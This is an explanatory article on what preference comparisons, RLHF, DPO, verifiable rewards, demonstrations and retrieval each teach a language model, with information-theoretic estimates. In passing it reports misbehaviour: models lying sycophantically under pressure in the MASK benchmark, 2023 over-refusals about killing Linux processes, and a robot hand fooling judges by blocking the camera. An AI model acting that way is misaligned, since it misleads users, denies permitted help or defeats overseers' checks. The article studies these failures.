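# What preference comparisons can teach a language model, and what needs other training signals

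## The training signals compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The facts it states, its manner and its refusals all come from those probabilities, which developers shape with several kinds of data. One kind is the preference comparison, in which a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training on these comparisons became famous in late 2022 with ChatGPT, whose behaviour OpenAI credited to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2026 it is one step among many. Developers also train models on huge collections of ordinary text, on example answers and on automatic checks of whether an answer is right, and they give models documents to use when they answer.

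Making a model more polite may require different signals, from among these five, than teaching it more chemistry.

### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that it gives high probability to whatever token actually comes next. For a text x₁, x₂, …, the loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

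L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to this sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The sum includes every token, whether it is a date or a comma. Continued pretraining later trains the model on more text with the same loss.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of a model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, also named Bush, but it gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

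A demonstration is an example response for the model to reproduce token by token, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the one above, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. The model then learns to answer questions without also learning to predict them. Fine-tuning also takes smaller steps than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. According to Lambert, the standard recipe of 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about ten thousand demonstrations, and Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

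### Preference comparisons, reward models and RLHF

To collect comparisons, a developer samples two responses to a prompt and asks a judge which is better. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert contrasts this with rating responses one at a time. An annotator who sees a single sentence about Paris on its own might give it four out of five, while an annotator who sees "Paris." next to a longer answer about the Eiffel Tower picks the longer one. The rating is cardinal feedback and the pick is ordinal. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

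Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and supposes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two responses, A and B, have equal scores, the judge picks A half the time. If A leads by one point, the judge picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a single score can't be read as a grade.

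A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that puts out a single number for a prompt x and a response y. For a pair in which the judge chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the weights much more. The trained reward model can then score responses that no judge has seen.

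Real judges may not fit the assumption. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that fitting scores to such data gives the nearest preferences that scores can express, with most weight on the pairs that occur most often. They also show that the assumption holds if the data is collected by taking the winners from one source and the losers, independently, from another. The right score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first source's probability of writing it and the second's. Any habit that distinguishes the two sources therefore affects the score, whether or not it is wanted. Lambert points out that even with human judges, a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and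 length.

In RLHF the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the model it started from. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π writes. The second is a penalty for drift. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

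KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), summed over responses y

Suppose the starting model gave two possible answers equal probability and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is then about 0.37 (with natural logarithms); it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. It is large when the trained model often writes things that the starting model almost never wrote. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

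Their method, DPO, trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. The optimal solution to the objective above multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a response's reward equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the reward-model loss, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the pairs by gradient descent. Because this loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, both responses often become less probable during training, with the rejected one falling further.

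### Verifiable rewards

A program can check some answers in place of a judge. Lambert uses the sum of the primes below 20 as an example. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, and a script extracts the number, compares it with 77 and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For code, the script runs unit tests. Training samples several responses to each problem and makes the ones that passed more likely, then repeats the process, sometimes hundreds of times on the same problems.

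The model learns from contrast between the samples, so a problem that it always or never solves gives no gradient. Many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Many developers of reasoning models (models that write long chains of working before they answer) also drop the KL penalty, because a check of this kind is harder to exploit than a learned score.

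### Retrieval

The simplest form of retrieval involves no training. When a question arrives, a search system finds a document and adds it to the model's input. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, write this as a small change to next-token prediction: p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) becomes p(xₜ | [d ; x₁, …, xₜ₋₁]), where d is the document that the search returned for the text so far. Earlier systems such as RETRO altered the network and needed further training. Ram and colleagues used an off-the-shelf keyword search, which let a model with 6.7 billion parameters predict text as well as a 66-billion-parameter model from the same family that didn't use retrieval.

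| Signal | Data | What the loss or score covers | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A large body of general text | Every token | Yes |
| Demonstrations | Prompts with example responses | Every token of the response | Yes |
| Preference comparisons | Pairs of responses, the better one marked | The difference in score between two whole responses | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | Problems with an automatic check | The result of the check on a whole response | Yes |
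| Retrieval | Documents found when the question arrives | Nothing: the document goes into the input | No |

### One question, five signals

Take a parent who types: "What is the capital of Australia? Please put it kindly, my daughter is seven and she's sure it's Sydney."

Pretraining data contains many sentences in which "Canberra" follows "the capital of Australia is", and training on each one raises the probability the model assigns to that word. The data also contains sentences by people who think the answer is Sydney, and training on those raises the probability of the mistake. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should learn about a misconception held by half the population, but should not assert it in half its answers. The pretraining loss doesn't mark which sentences are true, or indicate that someone who asks about a capital wants an answer rather than more questions about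 capitals.

A demonstration supplies a whole reply, such as "It's Canberra, but Sydney is a really good guess, because it's the biggest city." This gives the model both the fact and the tone. However, the loss weights "Canberra" and "really" equally, and the demonstration contains no information about the hundreds of other replies that would have worked as well, or about which changes to this one would be harmless and which would make it wrong.

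For a comparison, suppose the model has written the same warm reply and also a bare "Canberra." The judge picks the warm one. The judge may have preferred its warmth, its length or its remark about the biggest city, and a single label, which carries at most one bit of information, can't show which. Because both replies name the right city, the label carries no information about the capital. If the bare "Canberra." is instead paired with a charming reply that agrees with the daughter, the label does bear on the capital, provided the judge knows the right answer and cares about it more than about charm. If both replies are wrong, one saying Sydney and the other Melbourne, the judge can still choose between them, but the comparison doesn't supply the right answer.

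An automatic check for "Canberra" gives 1 to both correct replies, kind and curt, and 0 to "Sydney". It doesn't supply the right answer, so the model has to produce that itself in another sample. Code can check a few requirements of style, such as an instruction to write only in lower case, but not whether a reply is kind to a seven-year-old.

Retrieval adds an encyclopedia entry on Canberra to the model's input along with the question, so the model can copy the name from it. The entry contains nothing about how to speak to a child. Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next parent's question needs another search.

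### On-policy training

Training is on-policy when it uses responses from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning is on-policy by design. The model answers, gets a score, changes a little and answers again, so the feedback always applies to what it currently tends to write. Demonstrations mostly come from a human writer or a stronger model instead. Lambert notes that people who work on preferences use "on-policy" loosely, to include responses from the checkpoint just before preference training began. DPO on a fixed set of pairs is at best on-policy in that loose sense, though online variants sample fresh pairs during training.

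It is unsettled how much it matters for comparisons that the responses come from the model in training. Tülu 3 and the datasets of late 2024 suggested that at least some of them should. A year later, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, in line with a theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than their origin. Lambert reads the studies comparing reinforcement learning with DPO as showing that DPO performs slightly worse.

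Experiments that compare demonstrations with reinforcement learning usually change both the kind of feedback and who wrote the responses, so it is easy to confuse the effects of the two. These factors can also vary separately. For example, several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, finish training with on-policy distillation, in which specialist teacher models give token-by-token feedback on text the student wrote.

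### Knowledge, honesty, style and refusals

Knowledge, for a language model, means holding a true belief about the world, and "belief" needs a definition that an experimenter can use. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a neutral question, when nothing in the prompt rewards a false one, so long as it gives the same answer consistently. They ask three times, and for yes-or-no matters add two indirect questions. The model is accurate if the belief matches the truth. (Reasoning, the ability to reach an answer through intermediate steps, is a separate matter from having the answer in store.)

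Honesty is the match between what a model states and what it believes. Under the definition Ren and colleagues adopt, a lie is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to make the listener accept it. A model that believes the capital is Sydney and says so is honest but ignorant. If it believes the capital is Canberra but tells the parent "Sydney, she's quite right!", it is dishonest in a way called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Honesty about uncertainty falls under calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

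Accuracy and honesty also diverge in measurements. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to say something false, then compared its answers with its beliefs. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The honesty score counts only outright lies, so a model that dodged every question would get full marks, and the automatic grading agreed with human labels 86 per cent of the time. These limitations call for caution about the exact figures, but they hardly threaten the finding that greater accuracy did not make these models more honest.

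Style is a response's tone, length, and format, such as a paragraph or lists with headings. Two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow can give much the same advice in different styles. One might be "practice your slides a few times," while the other might begin by acknowledging that this sounds stressful.

A model can err by helping with something dangerous or by refusing something innocent. The best-known mistaken refusals date from 2023, when users asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and models lectured them on the ethics of harm. Lambert warns against blaming RLHF itself for these refusals. The instructions a company places before every conversation played a part, as did its guidelines for collecting training data.

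## Four views on what comparisons can teach

Researchers disagree about what preference comparisons can change in a model. The answer affects whether comparisons deserve blame for a mistaken refusal or credit for a correct answer. Some think comparisons only select among behaviours that the model learned in pretraining, while others think they can teach almost anything a judge can recognise. Some accept comparisons for tone and manners but want scores for goals such as correct reasoning. Others would rather put knowledge and values into the pretraining text. These views overlap, and several of the papers below support more than one.

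### Comparisons select from what pretraining supplied

Pretraining text includes writing by patient teachers, bored forum users and advertisers, and a pretrained model can continue a text in the style of any of them. Turning it into an assistant might then mean picking one style and keeping to it. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (the paper's word for the later training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

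*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* argues that if later training only has to show a model which format to use, a rather small set of examples should be enough. The paper tested this with 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons, so extending the result to comparisons is an inference. It's an easy inference to make, though, because a preference label can't supply a fact that neither response contains.

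If this view is right, comparisons should work quickly and then add little. They should change a model's tone and layout more than its scores on knowledge tests. Two models trained on the same comparisons should still differ about as much as their pretraining differed.

Lambert defends a looser version, the elicitation theory, in which developers get more out of a base model (one fresh from pretraining) by amplifying its valuable behaviours. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and systems, and the best teams gain more from that work than from a new chassis. His AI example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released a second version with mostly the same pretraining but new post-training (the training that follows pretraining),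 and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Post-training uses several signals, so it isn't clear how much of that gain came from comparisons.

Lambert nonetheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's scores on chat-style evaluations, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he also limits the elicitation theory, which he expects to hold only for lighter recipes, such as those that specialise an existing model, and not for frontier models that receive very large amounts of post-training.

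Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give the most exact statement of the selection idea in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, where they use it to argue against relying on comparisons. They describe a pretrained model as a fixed set of circuits, each of which turns a question into a response, plus a routing rule that assigns questions to circuits. In their account, post-training changes only the routing. As support, they cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example works well, that training on faulty chains of reasoning still helps, and that base models already show reasoning behaviours. On this view, a comparison shows which of two circuits did better on one question.

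### Comparisons can teach whatever a judge can recognise

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train machines on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but may be unable to demonstrate it. Many people who can't do a backflip, for example, can tell a good one from a bad one. It is also hard to demonstrate a movement for a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human one. An engineer could write a formula for the reward instead, but a formula that only approximates the engineer's intention often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the engineer wanted.

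Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that started with random movements. Every so often the program showed a person two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them. A group of neural networks, serving as the reward model, learned to predict these choices on the Bradley–Terry assumption, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to raise the predicted score. Its new attempts supplied the next clips, and the program favoured pairs on which the networks disagreed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

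OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the robot learned to backflip from about 900 bits of feedback and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied backward spin by a sum of terms for height and other quantities. The formula also produced a backflip, but one they considered much less elegant. They had supplied the 900 judgements themselves, so the comparison with the formula is only anecdotal.

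More importantly, the 900 bits of comparisons conveyed what to aim for, while the 70 hours of practice in the simulator taught the robot how to move its joints to get there. The robot had no pretraining, so the comparisons can't have selected a backflip from skills it already had. But they did depend on its early flailing occasionally producing something a little more like a flip than the rest.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. In simulated robotics, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. In Atari games, neither format was reliably better. People also had to keep providing comparisons as the program improved. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a program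 learning Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, extended the argument to language. They point out that training on demonstrations does not distinguish an invented fact from a different choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. A judge who compares whole summaries can ignore the synonym and reject the invented fact. A model trained on comparisons could therefore outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations.

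When Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on comparisons, judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43 per cent. With 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. The researchers expect the approach to suit any task in which people can compare samples, especially those where a good demonstration takes great skill or time. They did not run the fairest test, which would have spent equal effort on high-quality demonstrations, because collecting the data was too expensive.

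### Why judging may be easier than doing

RLHF usually outperforms DPO in practice, although in theory DPO should do at least as well. RLHF first trains a reward model on the comparisons. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, this step can lose information from the comparisons but never add any, and DPO skips it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same model under idealised conditions.

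To find out why, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, with the same human comparisons and starting model. For the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the training pairs came from the top and bottom of the ranking. Both routes used DPO with identical settings. The longer route's win rate was still 10 to 12 points higher.

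Their explanation is that a judge is often simpler than a performer, and so easier to learn. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only has to learn that good routes reach the exit without passing through a wall, and it can learn this from a wide variety of routes. To walk the maze, a model has to know the right turn at every junction, so it needs evidence about every junction. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. If the comparisons are first used to train a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to search among the models that are best by some simple judge's standard, a much smaller set than all possible models.

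This leads to two testable predictions. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do about as well as a large one. Reward models much smaller than the summariser did pick out good summaries nearly as well as reward models of the same size as the summariser. And if the advantage comes from judging summaries being easier than writing them, it should disappear when the two are equally hard.

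Swamy and colleagues ran two experiments in which writing a summary was hardly more complex than judging one. In the first, they cut the summaries to two words, and the advantage of the longer training method shrank to about one point at most. In the second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words that match a human-written reference in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference for each post, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The longer method brought no gain in this experiment.

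The experiments cover one task and one family of fairly small models, and the researchers claim only that, of the six explanations they considered, theirs has the least evidence against it. Their explanation suggests that comparisons should help most on long pieces of work that take a lot of effort to produce but little to assess. The researchers also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because enough comparisons would determine the right choice at every step.

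The backflip and maze examples support the use of comparisons for different reasons. In the backflip experiment, the person knows what a backflip looks like and the robot doesn't. In the maze, both methods start from the same comparisons but differ in what a network can most easily learn from them. Making comparisons easier to learn from can't correct the ones made by a judge who doesn't know the answer.

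### Rankings are the wrong format for substantive goals

Zhao and colleagues observe that the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use came from verifiable rewards. But no program can check the quality of a research report, a travel plan or a story. They argue that human comparisons wouldn't be enough for such tasks, however many there were and however accurate, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred response is.

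Suppose a model can't tell easy mathematics problems from hard ones at a glance, so it has to adopt one habit for all of them. On each of two easy problems, a direct answer is worth 1 and a carefully checked one 0.9, because the checking makes it longer. On a third, hard problem, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the checked one is still worth 0.9. A judge who compares the answers problem by problem prefers the direct habit two times out of three, yet the careful habit has the higher total, 2.7 points to 2. A program that graded only the final answers would also score the careful habit higher, by three correct answers to two.

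Such habits help a little on most questions and a great deal on a few, so they lose most comparisons and training makes them rarer. Zhao and colleagues think this is why comparisons have worked well for instruction following and safety but poorly for reasoning, which relies on rechecking steps even when the check turns out to be unnecessary. They prove that for any pretrained model, there are goals for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons produce a model far short of the best that post-training could reach.

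Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a larger lead wins more often, so the split among many judges might reveal the margin. Zhao and colleagues reply that this works only if disagreement follows the margin consistently and the developer knows in advance how the two are related. A hundred judges might all prefer the shorter of two correct proofs, even if each prefers it only slightly.

They propose adding a small amount of cardinal feedback. A judge could flag especially poor responses or state how much better the winner is. Using a result from voting theory, they calculate that the number of these judgements need only grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits.

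Developers of reasoning models have put growing amounts of computing power into training with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, reports that DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5 per cent of what it had used to pretrain the underlying model. By 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. This is good evidence of where developers see gains, but weaker evidence about the limits of comparisons, because the problems used in this training are mostly ones whose answers can be checked.

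### Knowledge and values belong in the text a model learns from

Comparisons come late in training, after the model has learned from nearly all the text it will train on. The argument for teaching knowledge earlier is that text can supply a fact, while a comparison can only favour an answer that already exists. Zhou and colleagues would accept this argument. On this view, a developer who wants a model to know more chemistry should train it on more chemistry text.

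The argument about values starts with internet text, which contains insults, falsehoods, private details and faulty code. A model that learns to imitate this text learns to produce all of these, and the developer then trains it to stop. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, doubt that a model can completely unlearn such behaviour, because large models are hard to make forget their training data, and the difficulty grows with size. Deleting the bad text isn't a good solution either, because it leaves less to learn from, and less varied data can make a model less robust.

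They propose keeping the text and labelling it. A program scores each sentence or line and puts a marker in front of it to show whether the score was good or bad, and the model learns from both kinds. When someone uses the model, the developer puts the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that marker in training. In their experiments this worked better than giving the same kind of feedback only in the last half or tenth of training, though the models had just 124 million parameters. The scores came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal data and a checker of code style, so the experiments are more about when to give feedback than about comparisons.

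Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, focus on what pretraining text says about AI. A good deal of it describes machines that deceive people or seek power, and a model told to act as an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions. They use "alignment prior" to mean the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws from when it plays a particular character. They argue that work on post-training tends to assume this prior is roughly neutral. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

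Their remedy is to add documents in which AI systems behave well. In their models, the benefit persisted through training on demonstrations and DPO, and they recommend using the method alongside post-training. If they and Korbak and colleagues are right, the same amount of feedback should have more effect the earlier a model receives it. Values that a model acquires only from comparisons should also be easier to override with hostile prompts or further training.

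### The questions that divide the views

The four views are largely compatible. Korbak and colleagues could replace their scoring programs with reward models trained on comparisons, which would bring human judgements into pretraining. An automatic check is an extreme case of a judge that is simpler than the performer, and Swamy and colleagues note that their reasoning extends to it. Zhao and colleagues would keep comparisons and add graded feedback. Lambert gives each signal its own stage: demonstrations for format and basic instruction-following, comparisons for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify (with a smaller gain in capability), and verifiable rewards wherever a check exists.

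Five disagreements remain.

1. Are a few bits enough, if they are the right ones? Nine hundred were enough for a backflip, because they identified a goal and the robot could practise. A table of boiling points is different. No amount of practice at writing will reveal them, so they have to come from the training data or from a document in the model's input.

2. Does later training add behaviours, or only select them? The RLHF objective may seem to settle this in favour of selection, since its optimal solution only reweights the starting model's responses, by the factor exp(r/β). But that factor can be enormous. If one response's reward exceeds that of all the others by 14β, and the starting model would have written it once in a million attempts, the optimal model writes it more than half the time. Whether to call that selection is partly a matter of words. In practice, a good deal depends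 on whether such a rare response ever turns up during training, so that something can reward it.

3. Does it matter that a comparison loses the margin? It matters most when a model has to apply one habit to many questions that it can't tell apart. It matters less if disagreement among judges reveals the margin, or if the model can recognise the hard questions and treat them differently.

4. Can judges see the property at all? OpenAI reported that a robot in training to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A reader can see the tone of a response directly, but can't tell by looking whether an unfamiliar date is right, or whether the model believes what it wrote.

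5. Do more comparisons help? When Stiennon and colleagues varied the number from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 per cent. If comparisons only select a format, the returns should run out early. If Zhao and colleagues are right, there are goals for which no number is enough. Korbak and colleagues do think that quantity matters, but they want the feedback to run through the whole of pretraining.

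## How much information one comparison carries

Comparisons could teach a backflip but not a table of boiling points, partly because each comparison has only two possible outcomes, which limits how much anyone can learn from it.

### The ceiling on one label

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer that people could mostly have guessed contains less. If the best prediction beforehand is that response A will win with probability p, the judge's label carries on average

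H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is the label's entropy. It equals 1 when p is one half, 0.53 when p is 0.88 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. A label therefore never carries more than one bit, however long the two responses are and however carefully the judge reads them.

Judges also get tired, misread things and have odd tastes, whereas a developer usually wants to know what judges in general would prefer. Suppose that each label matches this consensus with probability q, and that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Someone who already knew the consensus would still be unsure of the label, by an amount H(q). That part of the label is noise, so the label carries at most

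1 − H(q)

bits about the consensus. A judge who matches it 70 per cent of the time sounds fairly reliable, but this formula gives 0.12 bits, about an eighth of the maximum. Asking more judges helps. The majority of nine independent judges, each with a 70 per cent rate, matches the consensus about 90 per cent of the time. It doesn't help with a bias that most judges share, such as a liking for long answers, because a shared bias is part of the consensus.

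Models often act as judges too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are symmetric, one GPT-4 label at that rate carries at most 0.07 bits about what a human annotator would have picked.

Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. A judge who ranks K responses chooses among K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries up to log₂ K! bits, or about 4.6 bits for four responses. Ranking four responses settles six pairs, but some of those results follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds no information. An eight-point scale for comparing two responses carries up to 3 bits, so a developer who keeps only the winner discards up to 2 of those bits.

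A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison. The information in each token is its training loss measured in bits, which is 1 for a token with a probability of one half. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, training text typically carries about one bit per token. A 300-token demonstration then contains about 300 bits.

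| Feedback | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One comparison, judge matches the consensus 70 per cent of the time | 0.12 bits about the consensus |
| One comparison, perfect judge | 1 bit |
| One comparison on an eight-point scale | 3 bits |
| A ranking of four responses | 4.6 bits |
| A ranking of nine responses | 18.5 bits |
| A 300-token demonstration, at one bit per token | 300 bits |

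By this count, one demonstration carries as much information as about 2,500 comparisons by the 70 per cent judge. But the 300 bits measure what a model would need to memorise the text exactly, including every choice between "big" and "large".

### One reward per response

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Schulman and colleagues derive it for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers mostly use on language models. After each response the algorithm computes the advantage, meaning how far the reward was above or below the average for that prompt, and changes the weights by

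update = (direction that makes this response more likely) × advantage

The update's direction depends only on the model and the response it wrote. Neither contains anything new about what the developer wants, so all such information must come from the advantage, a single number. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the goal, regardless of the response's length or the model's size. In the usual shorthand, reinforcement learning gives O(1) bits, a constant number, per episode (one attempt at one prompt), while supervised training gives O(tokens), which grows with the length of the text.

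At one bit per attempt, a whole training run supplies little information. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with 32 attempts at each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, went through 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

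If a model receives so little information, it should need few weights to store it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest standard version adds about 3 million weights to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model learned mathematics from rewards, training only those weights worked as well as training all 8 billion. But in supervised training on large datasets, small versions of LoRA fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

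In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord makes a related estimate of the information gained per unit of computing. Pretraining can supply at most around 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because the model can already guess much of the text. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before a check passes or fails it, and a model working on a long software task may write a million. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the available information per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

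Comparisons of ordinary chat answers yield more information per token than that, up to one bit per 600 tokens for two 300-token answers. Comparisons can also provide more information than pass-or-fail checks when a model is still bad at a task. If the model solves one problem in a thousand, the result of a check carries about 0.01 bits because failure was almost certain. A judge who compares two failures can still say which came closer, and that label may carry a full bit. The same formula explains why developers of reasoning models prefer problems that the model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because each attempt in that range carries at least 0.72 bits.

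The largest dataset in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues had 64,000 comparisons. Each label carries at most one bit, so together they could teach a model at most 8 kilobytes about the judges' tastes. Scoring millions of fresh responses with a reward model doesn't raise this limit because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, sampling from the language model creates no new information.

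### Why a few bits can be enough

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading them as the amount a model learns. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

Pretraining and demonstrations supply far more information than a reward does, but most of it is about things the developer doesn't care about. The main reply to the argument from bits is that all the information in a reward concerns the goal, and a model that already has most of a skill may not need much. If it has a thousand habits and one of them would fix its answers, about ten bits are enough to pick out the right one. The reply fails for a model that has to learn French from nothing, because the missing words and grammar amount to far more than ten bits.

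In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain how training on rewards might separate the useful bits from the rest. Suppose a model answers the same problem many times. A feature that helps, such as checking a subtraction, appears more often in the answers that earn a reward. A feature that makes no difference appears equally often in rewarded and unrewarded answers, so its effects cancel out over many samples. A demonstration doesn't mark which features matter, so the model has to learn them all, which takes more capacity.

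They tested the idea by tightly limiting how much information training could add to the model. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added 13 trainable numbers, which the network's layers share and which scale a fixed set of random changes to the weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The model trained on school-level word problems from GSM8K, and an automatic check gave a reward when its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

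| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training on demonstrations worked best with at least a million parameters. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), so the 13 numbers hold at most a tiny fraction of that.

The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends on which baseline is used. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a figure they took from earlier work, and training 13 parameters improves on that by less than four points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3, a baseline also taken from the earlier work, to 50.1, and training every parameter raised it to 55.2. The comparison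 with demonstrations also mixes two factors, since the model wrote its own responses in reinforcement learning but not in supervised training.

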